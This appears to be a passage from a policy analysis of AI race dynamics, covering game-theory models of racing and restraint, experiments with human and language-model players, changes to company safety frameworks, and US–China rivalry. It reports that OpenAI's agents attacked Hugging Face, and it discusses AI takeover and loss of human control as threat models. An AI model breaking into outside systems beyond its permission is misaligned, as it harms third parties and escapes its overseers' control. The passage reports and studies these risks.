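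If winning is that dangerous, a state should prefer mutual restraint to winning alone, as in a trust dilemma. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with invented payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing while the rival holds back, 1 for mutual racing and 0 for holding back alone. If p is the chance that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 10p for restraint and 2p + (1 − p) for racing, so restraint is better once p is above 1/9, or about 11 per cent. They infer that an agreement could work even if inspections were far from perfect. In general, the more states prefer mutual restraint to a race, the less trust they need to hold back.

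*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gets the opposite result, a prisoner's dilemma, by assuming that states want to maximise their own capability minus a multiple of their rival's. Under that assumption, a state that pauses while its rival continues always loses. But the formula leaves out disaster, so a state would never stop, however high the risk. The paper defends this by arguing that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger and misalignment a prospective one. Some officials may think this way, but the argument gives no reason for them to keep doing so as the danger from misalignment gets closer.

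A stronger objection to the trust dilemma is that competitors can race for less than a decisive advantage. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, ordinary profits are enough to keep two firms racing at any hazard below the lower cutoff. The trust dilemma also depends on what leaders believe. A government confident that it can control superintelligence, win quickly and keep its institutions intact doesn't prefer mutual restraint, however dangerous the race really is. According to Roussel and colleagues, RAND's *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026) combines both games in one model and accounts for beliefs about costs and timelines.

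### Does it help to know what rivals are doing?

Conditional restraint requires each side to be able to tell whether the other is holding back. Fudenberg and Koh study what happens when developers keep new systems internal for a fixed period before deploying them, so rivals learn of progress late. During that period, a firm can cheat on a pacing arrangement without anyone responding. With g = 0.5, a six-month lag lets it build a lead worth three months of full-speed development, and it keeps that lead even if its rival then starts racing.

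Between the lower and upper cutoffs, pacing survives only if the lag is short enough. Below the lower cutoff no lag is short enough, and above the upper cutoff pacing can survive any lag. In the example with mild rivalry, a discount rate of 30 per cent and a constant hazard of 12 per cent, the longest tolerable lag is about 2.4 years. At a hazard of 10.5 per cent it falls to about six months, because pacing is then barely better than racing. With fierce rivalry and a hazard of 12 per cent, it is about eight months.

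This seems to contradict the 2013 model, in which secrecy about capabilities can be safer than openness, but the models differ in what a developer can do with the information. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose only once, so a team that learns its rival is close behind can use that knowledge only to decide how many precautions to drop. It can't offer to hold back if the rival does, or respond later if the rival cheats. In the pacing model, both firms know they start level. Each needs to learn whether the other is keeping to the agreed speed, and can punish a breach by racing. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust and make agreements harder to reach.

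Even with a single choice, openness increases the danger only when small leads are decisive. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this to two opposing effects. Rivals may relax if they discover that they are far apart, but they may cut corners if they discover that they are close.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example of each danger. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States built up its own force in response. By 1961, when it discovered the mistake, it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. In the opposite example, the launch of the Sputnik satellite in October 1957 publicly showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, which made Washington speed up a space programme it had been neglecting. They chose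 these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases can't also test it, but they do show that both mechanisms are plausible.

Information about restraint can also backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that stops can never restart, and its rival finds out after a random delay. If the delay is too long, neither firm may ever dare to stop, and disaster becomes certain. Fast enough detection solves this problem, but when each firm is only moderately confident that the other is rational, speeding up detection can at first make things worse. A firm that would soon learn that its rival had stopped loses little by waiting for the rival to stop first, so both may keep racing.

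A developer may also reveal its progress unintentionally when it warns about a danger. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that can publish verified evidence of a hazardous capability. The warning helps outsiders defend themselves, but it also suggests to a competitor that the laboratory has made progress. The competitor may then speed up even though it believes the warning. More advanced laboratories have more to lose if a competitor speeds up, so they stay silent more often. If a laboratory's only reward for warning is a lower risk of accident, its voluntary warnings still reduce the risk overall. Subsidies can remove that guarantee by paying for warnings that provoke too much racing.

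As an example of how quickly competitors can react, Ding cites OpenAI's report that it started working on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question in mathematics, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. OpenAI was reacting to news of progress rather than to a safety warning, but a warning can also reveal progress.

| Model | What rivals learn | How they can respond | Effect of more openness |
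|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Each other's capability | One choice of safety level | Can raise risk, mainly when enmity is high |
| Emery-Xu and colleagues | Each other's capability | One choice of safety level | Lowers risk unless small leads are decisive |
| Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* | Whether the other has stopped | Stop permanently | Helps if fast enough, but can hurt at moderate trust |
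| Fudenberg and Koh, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* | Whether the other is pacing | Change speed at any time | Makes pacing easier |
| Ding | Evidence of a hazard | Speed up the next investment | Helps defenders, but can provoke rivals |

The most useful information would therefore show that a developer is keeping its promise without showing how capable its systems are, but the same evidence often shows both. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance can expose secrets that matter for security. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an outside evaluator inside each company. If the evaluator told rivals only whether the company was keeping to the agreed pace, this could shorten the lag without giving them details they could use to catch up.

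### The numbers nobody has

Company accounts might eventually give rough values for α and β, the effects of progress on a firm's own profits and on its rival's. The hazard is much harder to estimate because there has never been an AI catastrophe from which to calculate a frequency. There is also no common scale for progress in safety and in capabilities. Without one, we can only guess at g and at the more urgent question of whether today's frontier is already above the threshold.

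The models of states have similar gaps. W and C depend on what governments would be willing to risk, which they have little reason to disclose to a rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues admit that decisiveness is hard to quantify, and suggest judging it from how certain competitors sound about their own progress. This is a poor measure because executives in the industry have commercial reasons to sound certain.

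These gaps affect behaviour because competitors act on their own estimates. In the example with a cutoff of 10 per cent, a firm that puts the hazard at 12 per cent would like to pace. If its rival puts the hazard at 5 per cent, the rival expects to gain by racing whatever the first firm does. Even perfect monitoring would only confirm that the rival was racing, without giving it a reason to stop.

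## Do people and companies take more risks when they compete?

The models in the last two sections describe competitors who work out their interests correctly. Real people often don't, so the models need to be checked against how people actually behave. Experiments can show how individuals choose between speed and safety, but only when the stakes are small. AI companies make this choice with real stakes, but it is much harder to tell what caused their decisions.

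### An AI race between volunteers

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026), Fernández Domingos and Han had pairs of online volunteers run competing technology companies in a game. In each round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They could see each other's past moves, progress and accumulated risk. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

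The company in front at the end won 100 units of experimental currency, and tied companies split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, and an Unsafe move always paid more than a Safe one: 2.4 instead of 1 if the rival played Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 if the rival played Unsafe.

A winner that had played Unsafe could suffer a setback at the end and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. A company that finished second got no prize and faced no risk of a setback.

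The table applies these rules to a race of nine rounds, the expected length, and shows what player A can expect to earn.

| Moves | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always play Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| A plays Unsafe once, B never | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| A always plays Unsafe, B never | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both always play Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| A always plays Safe, B always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

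A player needs only one Unsafe move to beat a rival who never makes one. That move raises A's expected earnings by about two-thirds, even at a maximum risk of 90 per cent. But always playing Unsafe is a very bad strategy for a winner unless the maximum risk is low.

Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their main predictions in advance. They expected people to play Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90 per cent than at 60, and they expected a player's general appetite for risk, which they measured with a separate gambling task, to affect the choice. Neither prediction held. Unsafe play was equally common at 60 and 90 per cent, and appetite for risk predicted nothing. They added the 10 per cent group afterwards, and its members did play Unsafe somewhat more often. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regressions and effect sizes agree on this one.)

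The findings that drew attention came from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data are in and is more likely to turn up flukes. It covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest pattern was that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. In the two fullest regressions the coefficient for this is 0.61 and 0.64, which means that a rival's Unsafe move multiplied the odds of an Unsafe reply by 1.8 to 1.9. For a player who would otherwise have chosen Unsafe half the time, the chance rises to about 65 per cent. (Strictly, these figures apply to players who had themselves just played Safe in a roughly level race.)

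The size of this effect depends on the method. Fernández Domingos and Han had planned to use a model that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play. In that model the coefficient falls to 0.28, which raises the odds by about a third and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The results of the two methods also differ on whether a player's own last move matters. It is therefore plausible that players copy a rival's risk-taking, but the strength of the effect is uncertain.

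The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played Safe, being one step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe move by about a third. When both had just played Unsafe, players who were behind were estimated to be slightly less likely to choose Unsafe again. A simpler regression that averages over all situations shows no clear effect of position, but it could hide a real one because bold players choose Unsafe more often and get ahead by doing so.

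A player who is behind can also have a reason to take risks without being afraid of losing. Someone who expects to finish second has no setback to worry about and earns more in every round by playing Unsafe. Weak teams in the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues have the same incentive.

A larger limitation is that the experiment did not test whether competition increases risk-taking. Every participant had a rival and the same prize to win, so there is no group of people working alone to compare them with. Fernández Domingos and Han cite earlier contest experiments that come closer to this comparison. In those, people often took greater risks when doing so improved their relative performance, when they were unlikely to win, and when the winner took a larger share. The size of the effect varied with the details of the contest.

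### The same race with language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had seven language models play a version of the two-company race and compared them with the human volunteers. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 54 per cent for GPT-5.4-nano. The three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent.

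The models' play also varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players. Three mostly Safe patterns covered 95 per cent of GPT-5-nano's games, and Claude Opus 5 used only two patterns, both starting with a Safe move from each side. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games fitted none of the eleven patterns.

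The best predictor of choices also differed between players. It was mainly the rival's last move for people and Claude Sonnet 5, the gap between the two companies for GPT-5-nano, and the level of risk for two Gemini models. The result for people comes from the same volunteers as before, so it is not a second confirmation.

Some of the models may not have understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model outside the group of seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the current state of the race only 37 per cent of the time and the expected payoff only 17 per cent. When they retold the game as different stories with the same payoffs, the model's rate of Unsafe play ranged from zero to about a third.

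Instructions could reverse the effect of falling behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading. After the researchers told it that its company's executive was comfortable with large risks, it chose Unsafe 50 per cent of the time when last and 63 per cent when leading. How cautiously an AI agent makes decisions for a competing company might therefore depend on the model and the wording of its instructions. The results are a poor guide to how human executives would behave.

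### Why a private setback is not a shared disaster

In both versions of the game, players who took risks endangered only their own winnings. An AI takeover would harm everyone, including developers that had held back. This difference could make developers either more or less cautious than the players. Many people who would gamble with their own money would refuse to gamble with other people's lives. But caution protects a developer less, because a rival can cause the disaster anyway, whereas a volunteer who always played Safe was certain to keep their winnings.

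The volunteers also knew the exact chance of a setback, couldn't negotiate and decided alone within a few minutes. A company's leaders have to guess at the danger, but they can talk to rivals, lobby for rules and listen to employees who object. The experiment makes it more plausible that risk-taking spreads from one competitor to another. It can't show how far that would go with human survival at stake, so the companies' own records matter more.

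### Safeguards that depend on what rivals do

Most leading AI companies have published a safety framework, a policy that lists the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require once a model has them. Some now allow the company to loosen its safeguards if a competitor doesn't have comparable ones.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before OpenAI releases a model with "High" capability in an area of severe risk. For the more dangerous "Critical" level, it requires them during development too. But if OpenAI can confirm that another developer has released such a model without comparable safeguards, it may lower its own requirements, provided it judges that doing so does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announces the change publicly, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune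 (2025) reported that the clause immediately drew criticism.

The third condition stops OpenAI from lowering its safeguards all the way to a rival's level, but the least careful developer still determines how low the minimum can go. The first condition can fail when several companies apply it in turn. Once one company has released a dangerous model without safeguards, each further release may add little to the total risk. Several companies could therefore each meet the condition and together create a risk that none of them would have accepted at the start.

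Anthropic's policy had a similar clause before OpenAI's did. According to GovAI, the first version in 2023 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor on course to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, widened this to cover any developer about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. OpenAI added its clause six months later. It may have copied Anthropic's, or both companies may have responded to the same pressure.

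Competition clearly shaped these clauses, since a rival's conduct triggers them. But they only permit a company to loosen its safeguards, which it may never do. They show that both companies expected competition to strain their safeguards, which is weaker evidence than an actual case of loosening.

### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it gave up its unilateral commitment to pause. The original wording was already hedged. As quoted by PC Gamer, the policy "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The widened escape clause weakened the commitment further. GovAI's analysts say they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, but they fault the company for letting people believe the promise was binding.

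Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can achieve what all of them want. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy concedes that "this situation has not yet arisen", so Anthropic was responding to competition it expected rather than to a rival that had already forced it to change.

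In its announcement of the policy, Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons:

- The thresholds were hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that it was high either.
- The federal government had moved towards promoting competitiveness and growth, and safety had made little headway there.
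- Some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. RAND, a research institute, had described the highest security standard as "currently not possible".

GovAI also points to a flaw in Anthropic's old policy. A model that crossed a threshold could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that any model had crossed one.

Competition explains only some of this. Vague thresholds would trouble even a company with no rivals. But if a security standard were impossible to meet, that company could wait until it became possible and lose little. Competition makes waiting more harmful to a company, so it was probably a necessary part of the decision, even if it wasn't the only reason. Some scepticism is still reasonable, because blaming competitors is more comfortable for a company than admitting that it wants to keep growing.

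The change also did less than some headlines suggested. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and what it gave up was the promise of stronger ones later. Protection against theft by hostile states, for example, became a recommendation for the whole industry. In place of the old promise, the policy contains three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
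|---|---|
| Anthropic has, or will soon have, a highly capable model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed to show that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with such models can make a strong case that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall safety, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

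A model counts as "highly capable" here only if it can automate or dramatically speed up the work of a top research team in a field such as AI or weapons development. The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still has the appendix with these commitments.

The first two commitments closely follow the game theory. A leader that uses its lead to work on safety is doing what the 2013 model predicts when capabilities are public. A developer that is careful as long as everyone else is careful is playing the cooperative strategy in a trust dilemma. But the commitments apply only if Anthropic is confident about what every relevant competitor is building or how safe it is, and competitors have good reasons to keep both secret. If two companies are close together in the race and can't see each other's safeguards, neither commitment applies.

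### Shorter tests and impatient investors

Other signs of corner-cutting are harder to interpret. The Decoder noted in 2025 that OpenAI had reportedly shortened its safety reviews significantly since the release of GPT-4, as the models predict for a tight race. But OpenAI was also automating many of its tests, and an automated test can take less time without being less thorough. Determining whether OpenAI had cut corners would require knowing whether the shorter reviews missed more problems.

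The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that in July OpenAI had disbanded the team responsible for preparing for severe risks (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). OpenAI denies this and says the team remains. A reorganisation would not prove that competition was to blame, since companies reorganise for many reasons.

Pressure from investors can also look like pressure from rivals. AI companies have raised and spent enormous sums on the expectation of rapid growth. Martin points out that AI now accounts for so much investment that a decision that costs these companies money would probably affect the whole US economy. A company with no competitors would still have to justify its spending to shareholders, and a slowdown would delay the revenue they were counting on. If investors are the main source of the pressure, an agreement among rivals would relieve only part of it.

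### A slowdown that no competitor asked for

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is evidence that companies can show restraint while competing. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. Many other research tasks remained paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems. The company estimated that its expanded monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the activity it was checking.

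OpenAI said it slowed down because its agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before and because early evidence suggested that its upcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Its framework already required extra safeguards during the development of such a model. The incident and the policy together seem to have led OpenAI to slow down without another company having to do so first.

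Two weeks is a short time, however, and a company that has just lost control of its agents in public needs to reassure its customers and the government. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI would stop for a year while its competitors caught up. It fits a modest version of the race argument, in which competition discourages restraint but a frightening enough event can outweigh that pressure.

### The November statement against Anthropic

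On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The coalition accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, also signed.

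The organisers accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, weakening its safety policy in February, and lobbying to weaken AI safety bills. Anthropic did weaken its promise to pause, but not the safeguards already in place. The organisers' statement also says that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is hard to reconcile with the company's public announcement and long explanation of the change.

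Amodei defended Anthropic's general approach in an essay published two months before the statement. He argues that if careful companies refused to build the technology, the world would lose its benefits or authoritarian governments would control it, but that building it too fast would be reckless. He says Anthropic has therefore sought "a middle way" and tried to put caution ahead of speed, and that it has supported well-considered regulation even when critics accused it of seeking rules that favoured itself.

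The two sides disagree about Anthropic's motives as well as its conduct. Amodei describes a company under pressure from a race it wants to slow. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, describes "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". In the 2013 model, either motive can lead to the same behaviour. A team that sincerely believes a rival's victory would be terrible has high enmity, so it takes more risks. If Anthropic is sincere about safety, that concern could therefore make it race harder.

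### Can competition improve safety?

Anthropic's main answer to such criticism is the "race to the top", in which a company that publishes a strong policy puts pressure on its rivals to match it. Governments can then turn the common standard into law.

There is some evidence that this has happened. Anthropic published the first safety framework of its kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within a few months. GovAI counts 11 other companies that have since done so. Some competitors also introduced filters like Anthropic's against requests for help with biological weapons. Laws in California and New York, and the European Union's code of practice for AI developers, now require companies to publish such frameworks.

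The order of events suggests that Anthropic's example mattered, but it doesn't prove that rivalry was the reason. Governments held their first international summit on AI safety, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023, so companies had political reasons to publish a policy around then. They may also have found the idea useful. A better test would be whether companies with weak frameworks lost customers or researchers to those with strong ones.

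Anthropic has better evidence about how the policy affected its own behaviour. It says that having to meet its own standard pushed it to develop more accurate filters for dangerous content, and it activated the full set of safeguards for the relevant models in May 2025. This counts in favour of binding commitments, but competition had little to do with it, because the company was trying to satisfy its own rule.

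Any companies that raised their standards because Anthropic did may also follow it in lowering them. GovAI's analysts worry that other companies will use Anthropic's change in February as an excuse to drop their own promises to pause, without adding the new public risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time.

Cost probably determines whether companies copy each other's caution or each other's risk-taking. Anthropic says it could introduce its 2025 safeguards at a reasonable cost, and those are the ones some rivals have copied. It promises to match a competitor's better safeguard only when the cost is similar or lower. Pausing is the most expensive precaution, and no leading company has gained an advantage by promising to do it. Amodei still hopes for a race to the top, and in September he committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. But he also asked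 governments to require the other companies to do the same, which suggests he doesn't expect competition alone to make them do it.

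## Does rivalry between the United States and China rule out restraint?

In September 2026, Amodei called for a slowdown and asked democratic governments to coordinate it and negotiate with China. President Trump rejected the idea within days and gave China as his reason, telling reporters, "We're leading China in AI" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, said a moratorium would make the country lose its edge over China, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) quotes both in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in Global Times, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper.

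### "If we slow down, China wins"

Spelled out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. China is racing to build superintelligence and would carry on if the United States stopped.
2. The first country to build it will gain a decisive and lasting advantage.
3. The American lead is small enough for a pause to erase it.
4. China would not slow down in return.

If all four are true, an American pause doesn't prevent a dangerous system, because an authoritarian government that may be no more careful builds it instead.

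Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave probably the most persuasive version of this argument in June 2024. He argued that a country well ahead of its rivals can "cash in" part of its lead by slowing down when alignment work most needs the time. On this view, racing now makes restraint possible later. But a lead helps safety only if the leading country does slow down, and every reason for not slowing down today will still apply then. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumed the US government would want a safety regime, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does.

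Trump also denies that there is a danger. In a phone call to a conference on 14 September, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said that "the robots are not going to be taking over the world". If he is right, there is no need to slow down, whatever China does. The China argument matters to people who think the danger is real, because they have to weigh the risk of losing the lead against the risk of a takeover.

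Some opponents of a slowdown make exceptions. Sacks told AI companies to slow down without waiting for anyone's permission if their unreleased models were frightening enough. If all the leading companies took his advice, the United States would lose as much of its lead as it would under a law with the same effect. In June the White House banned two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for a couple of weeks, fearing that people could bypass their cybersecurity safeguards. The ban applied to finished models and not to the training of stronger ones, but the administration was evidently willing to hold back a leading American company when it was worried enough.

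### Is China racing for superintelligence?

The public evidence suggests that the United States and China are not in an AI arms race, at least not yet. Rendall and colleagues point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which benefit from policies that favour competition over regulation.

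China's chip purchases also suggest that its government is not racing to superintelligence. Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced AI chip that Chinese companies can buy under licence, yet Bessent spoke in November of "a paucity of orders", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A government determined to reach superintelligence first would presumably want every good chip it could get. Bessent says orders are low because China is trying to build its own chips. If so, China currently puts independence from American suppliers ahead of speed, though it could also be preparing for a longer race. A secret programme would not show up in official speeches.

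The argument against a pause can hold without this premise, because Chinese companies could overtake a paused competitor just by continuing to improve their products. Whether Beijing wants superintelligence matters more for the fourth premise, since a government that isn't set on building it has less to give up by agreeing to stop.

The premise could also become true because Americans believe it. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it becomes convinced that the United States is already racing.

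### Would the first superintelligence settle the contest?

To dominate a nuclear power, a country would need a way to neutralise its rival's weapons. Some analysts think superintelligence could do this by locating submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by building an impenetrable missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon replies that countermeasures could defeat such efforts, even if a superintelligence directed them. Others expect espionage to give the loser of the race the same technology before long, though no one can test any of these claims yet.

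A decisive advantage also may not last. If a rival can copy the winner's technology within months, the winner has to use its advantage quickly, by disarming the rival or shutting down its AI projects. A government unwilling to do either would gain much less from finishing first than the slogan "whoever wins AI, wins" implies. The premise is most plausible if capabilities jump very quickly, but as Katzke and Futerman argue, that is also when the winner would find it hardest to keep control.

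### How much of its lead would a pause cost?

Chinese developers are some months behind, and Ahmed's warning was that the gap could reach nine months. Suppose it does, and that China keeps going at full speed while the United States slows down. The result is simple arithmetic:

| American speed | China catches up after | Delay gained for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of full speed | 36 months | 9 months |
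| Half speed | 18 months | 9 months |
| Complete halt | 9 months | 9 months |

The last column is the same in every row because China reaches each level of capability nine months after the United States would have reached it at full speed. Slowing down gently makes the lead last longer but doesn't increase the total delay. The United States could halt alone for six months and still be three months ahead, but that margin is thin when nobody can measure the gap precisely.

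The dispute over distillation suggests that China's speed depends partly on America's, contrary to what this calculation assumes. On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict customers from using it to build competing models.

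*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks that July. It also quotes an unnamed US official who said Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called distillation one factor among several.

If the official is right, the case against a pause gets weaker. Distillation can help a model catch up with the one it learns from, but it is much less useful for getting ahead. During an American halt, Chinese companies could keep learning from existing models but would have no stronger ones to copy. If they could progress at only half their present speed without newer American models, a nine-month lead would last through eighteen months of a complete halt. If distillation is only a minor factor, the lead would last closer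 to nine months.

A shortage of chips may also make overtaking harder than catching up. Bessent thinks China's own chips are "probably many years behind", although he has an interest in showing that the administration's restrictions work. In mid-November the Commerce Department tightened those restrictions, including for overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. A Chinese developer short of chips might match a paused American model but struggle to train a much better one.

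The third premise therefore holds for a long halt by the United States alone. It is much weaker for a short one, and it doesn't apply to a halt that both countries observe.

### Would China slow down too?

Beijing first responded to the September proposals by dismissing the calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", according to TechRadar's *Pacing the Frontier*, a news feature with the same title as the July petition by AI employees. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt global AI governance and serve "no one's interests". The Chinese experts in Qi's article see no real conflict between Americans who want to slow down and those who don't, because they think both camps want to contain China.

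Chinese officials have some reason to suspect that some American proposals to slow down are meant to make the United States safer while keeping it ahead. Amodei wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the world, and he wants democracies to slow down only as much as their lead allows. If Beijing rejected such a proposal, that would be weak evidence about how it would respond to an offer of equal limits.

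Other Chinese statements have been warmer. In July another spokesperson, Lin Jian, said China was willing to act on what the two leaders had agreed about AI, as reported in Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). On 24 September President Xi told Trump that AI "must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to the official Chinese account, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026).

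None of these statements includes an offer to build less. The remark about not guarding against each other may also be a complaint about chip restrictions, in which case China could want cooperation partly to get better hardware. But the Trump administration opposes a slowdown, so it has had no reason to ask Beijing for one, and nobody can say that China has refused. In a trust dilemma, if one side is certain that the other would refuse, that is enough to keep both racing, even if the belief is wrong.

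### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi had already discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The September state visit produced texts. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passages from the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and from a statement by China's State Council.

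The table separates those texts from what officials said in November.

| Date in 2026 | Form | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | White House text | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting next by November, and a communication channel for incidents |
| 26 September | State Council text | The same dialogue and channel, under the name "AI", with the next exchange in November |
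| 19 November | Leaders' remarks in Shenzhen | Trump opposes global rules that could constrain AI; Xi calls for coordination on safety |
| 20 November | Bessent's account on television | The leaders agreed that humans must be involved in military decisions |

The September texts match closely, and a channel for incidents could be useful. If AI agents from one country broke into computers in the other, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the government of the agents' country could explain that it had not ordered an attack. The two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the passages on AI in the two texts don't limit what either country may build.

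The two governments' accounts differ even on what to call AI. The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China kept "AI" in its own text, and its Foreign Ministry said only that it respected the American choice, according to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026). The disagreement is trivial, but it is a reason not to rely on one government's description of what both accepted.

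That caution matters more for the military agreement in November. Bessent first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human involved. The second version would let AI systems act alone in smaller operations. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it would work.

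In public at the same summit, Trump opposed global AI rules while Xi urged the two countries to address security risks together, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said the military agreement had nothing to do with the competition over AI, and that American laboratories still needed to keep their lead. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

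The talks show that the two governments can agree on small measures to prevent accidents and misunderstandings while competing hard. They have not yet tried to agree on the speed of development.

### The three risks of racing

People who object that China will win consider only the danger of slowing down. In their October 2026 paper on the triple risk of an AI race, Rendall and colleagues examine the dangers of not slowing down: the United States could lose anyway, the race could lead to war, and people could lose control of AI.

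The simplest risk of racing is losing. At most one country can win, and racing doesn't guarantee that it will be the United States. A policy meant to keep the United States ahead could even make it lose by provoking China into a much larger effort.

War could start in several ways. Militaries that automate their forces have less time to think in a crisis, and a weaker state that fears a sudden attack might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system for automating a launch is a precedent. AI capabilities are harder to count than missiles, so two countries could each believe they were stronger and go to war expecting to win. A state that expected to lose might attack first, as Katzke and Futerman warned. Taiwan adds to the danger because it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

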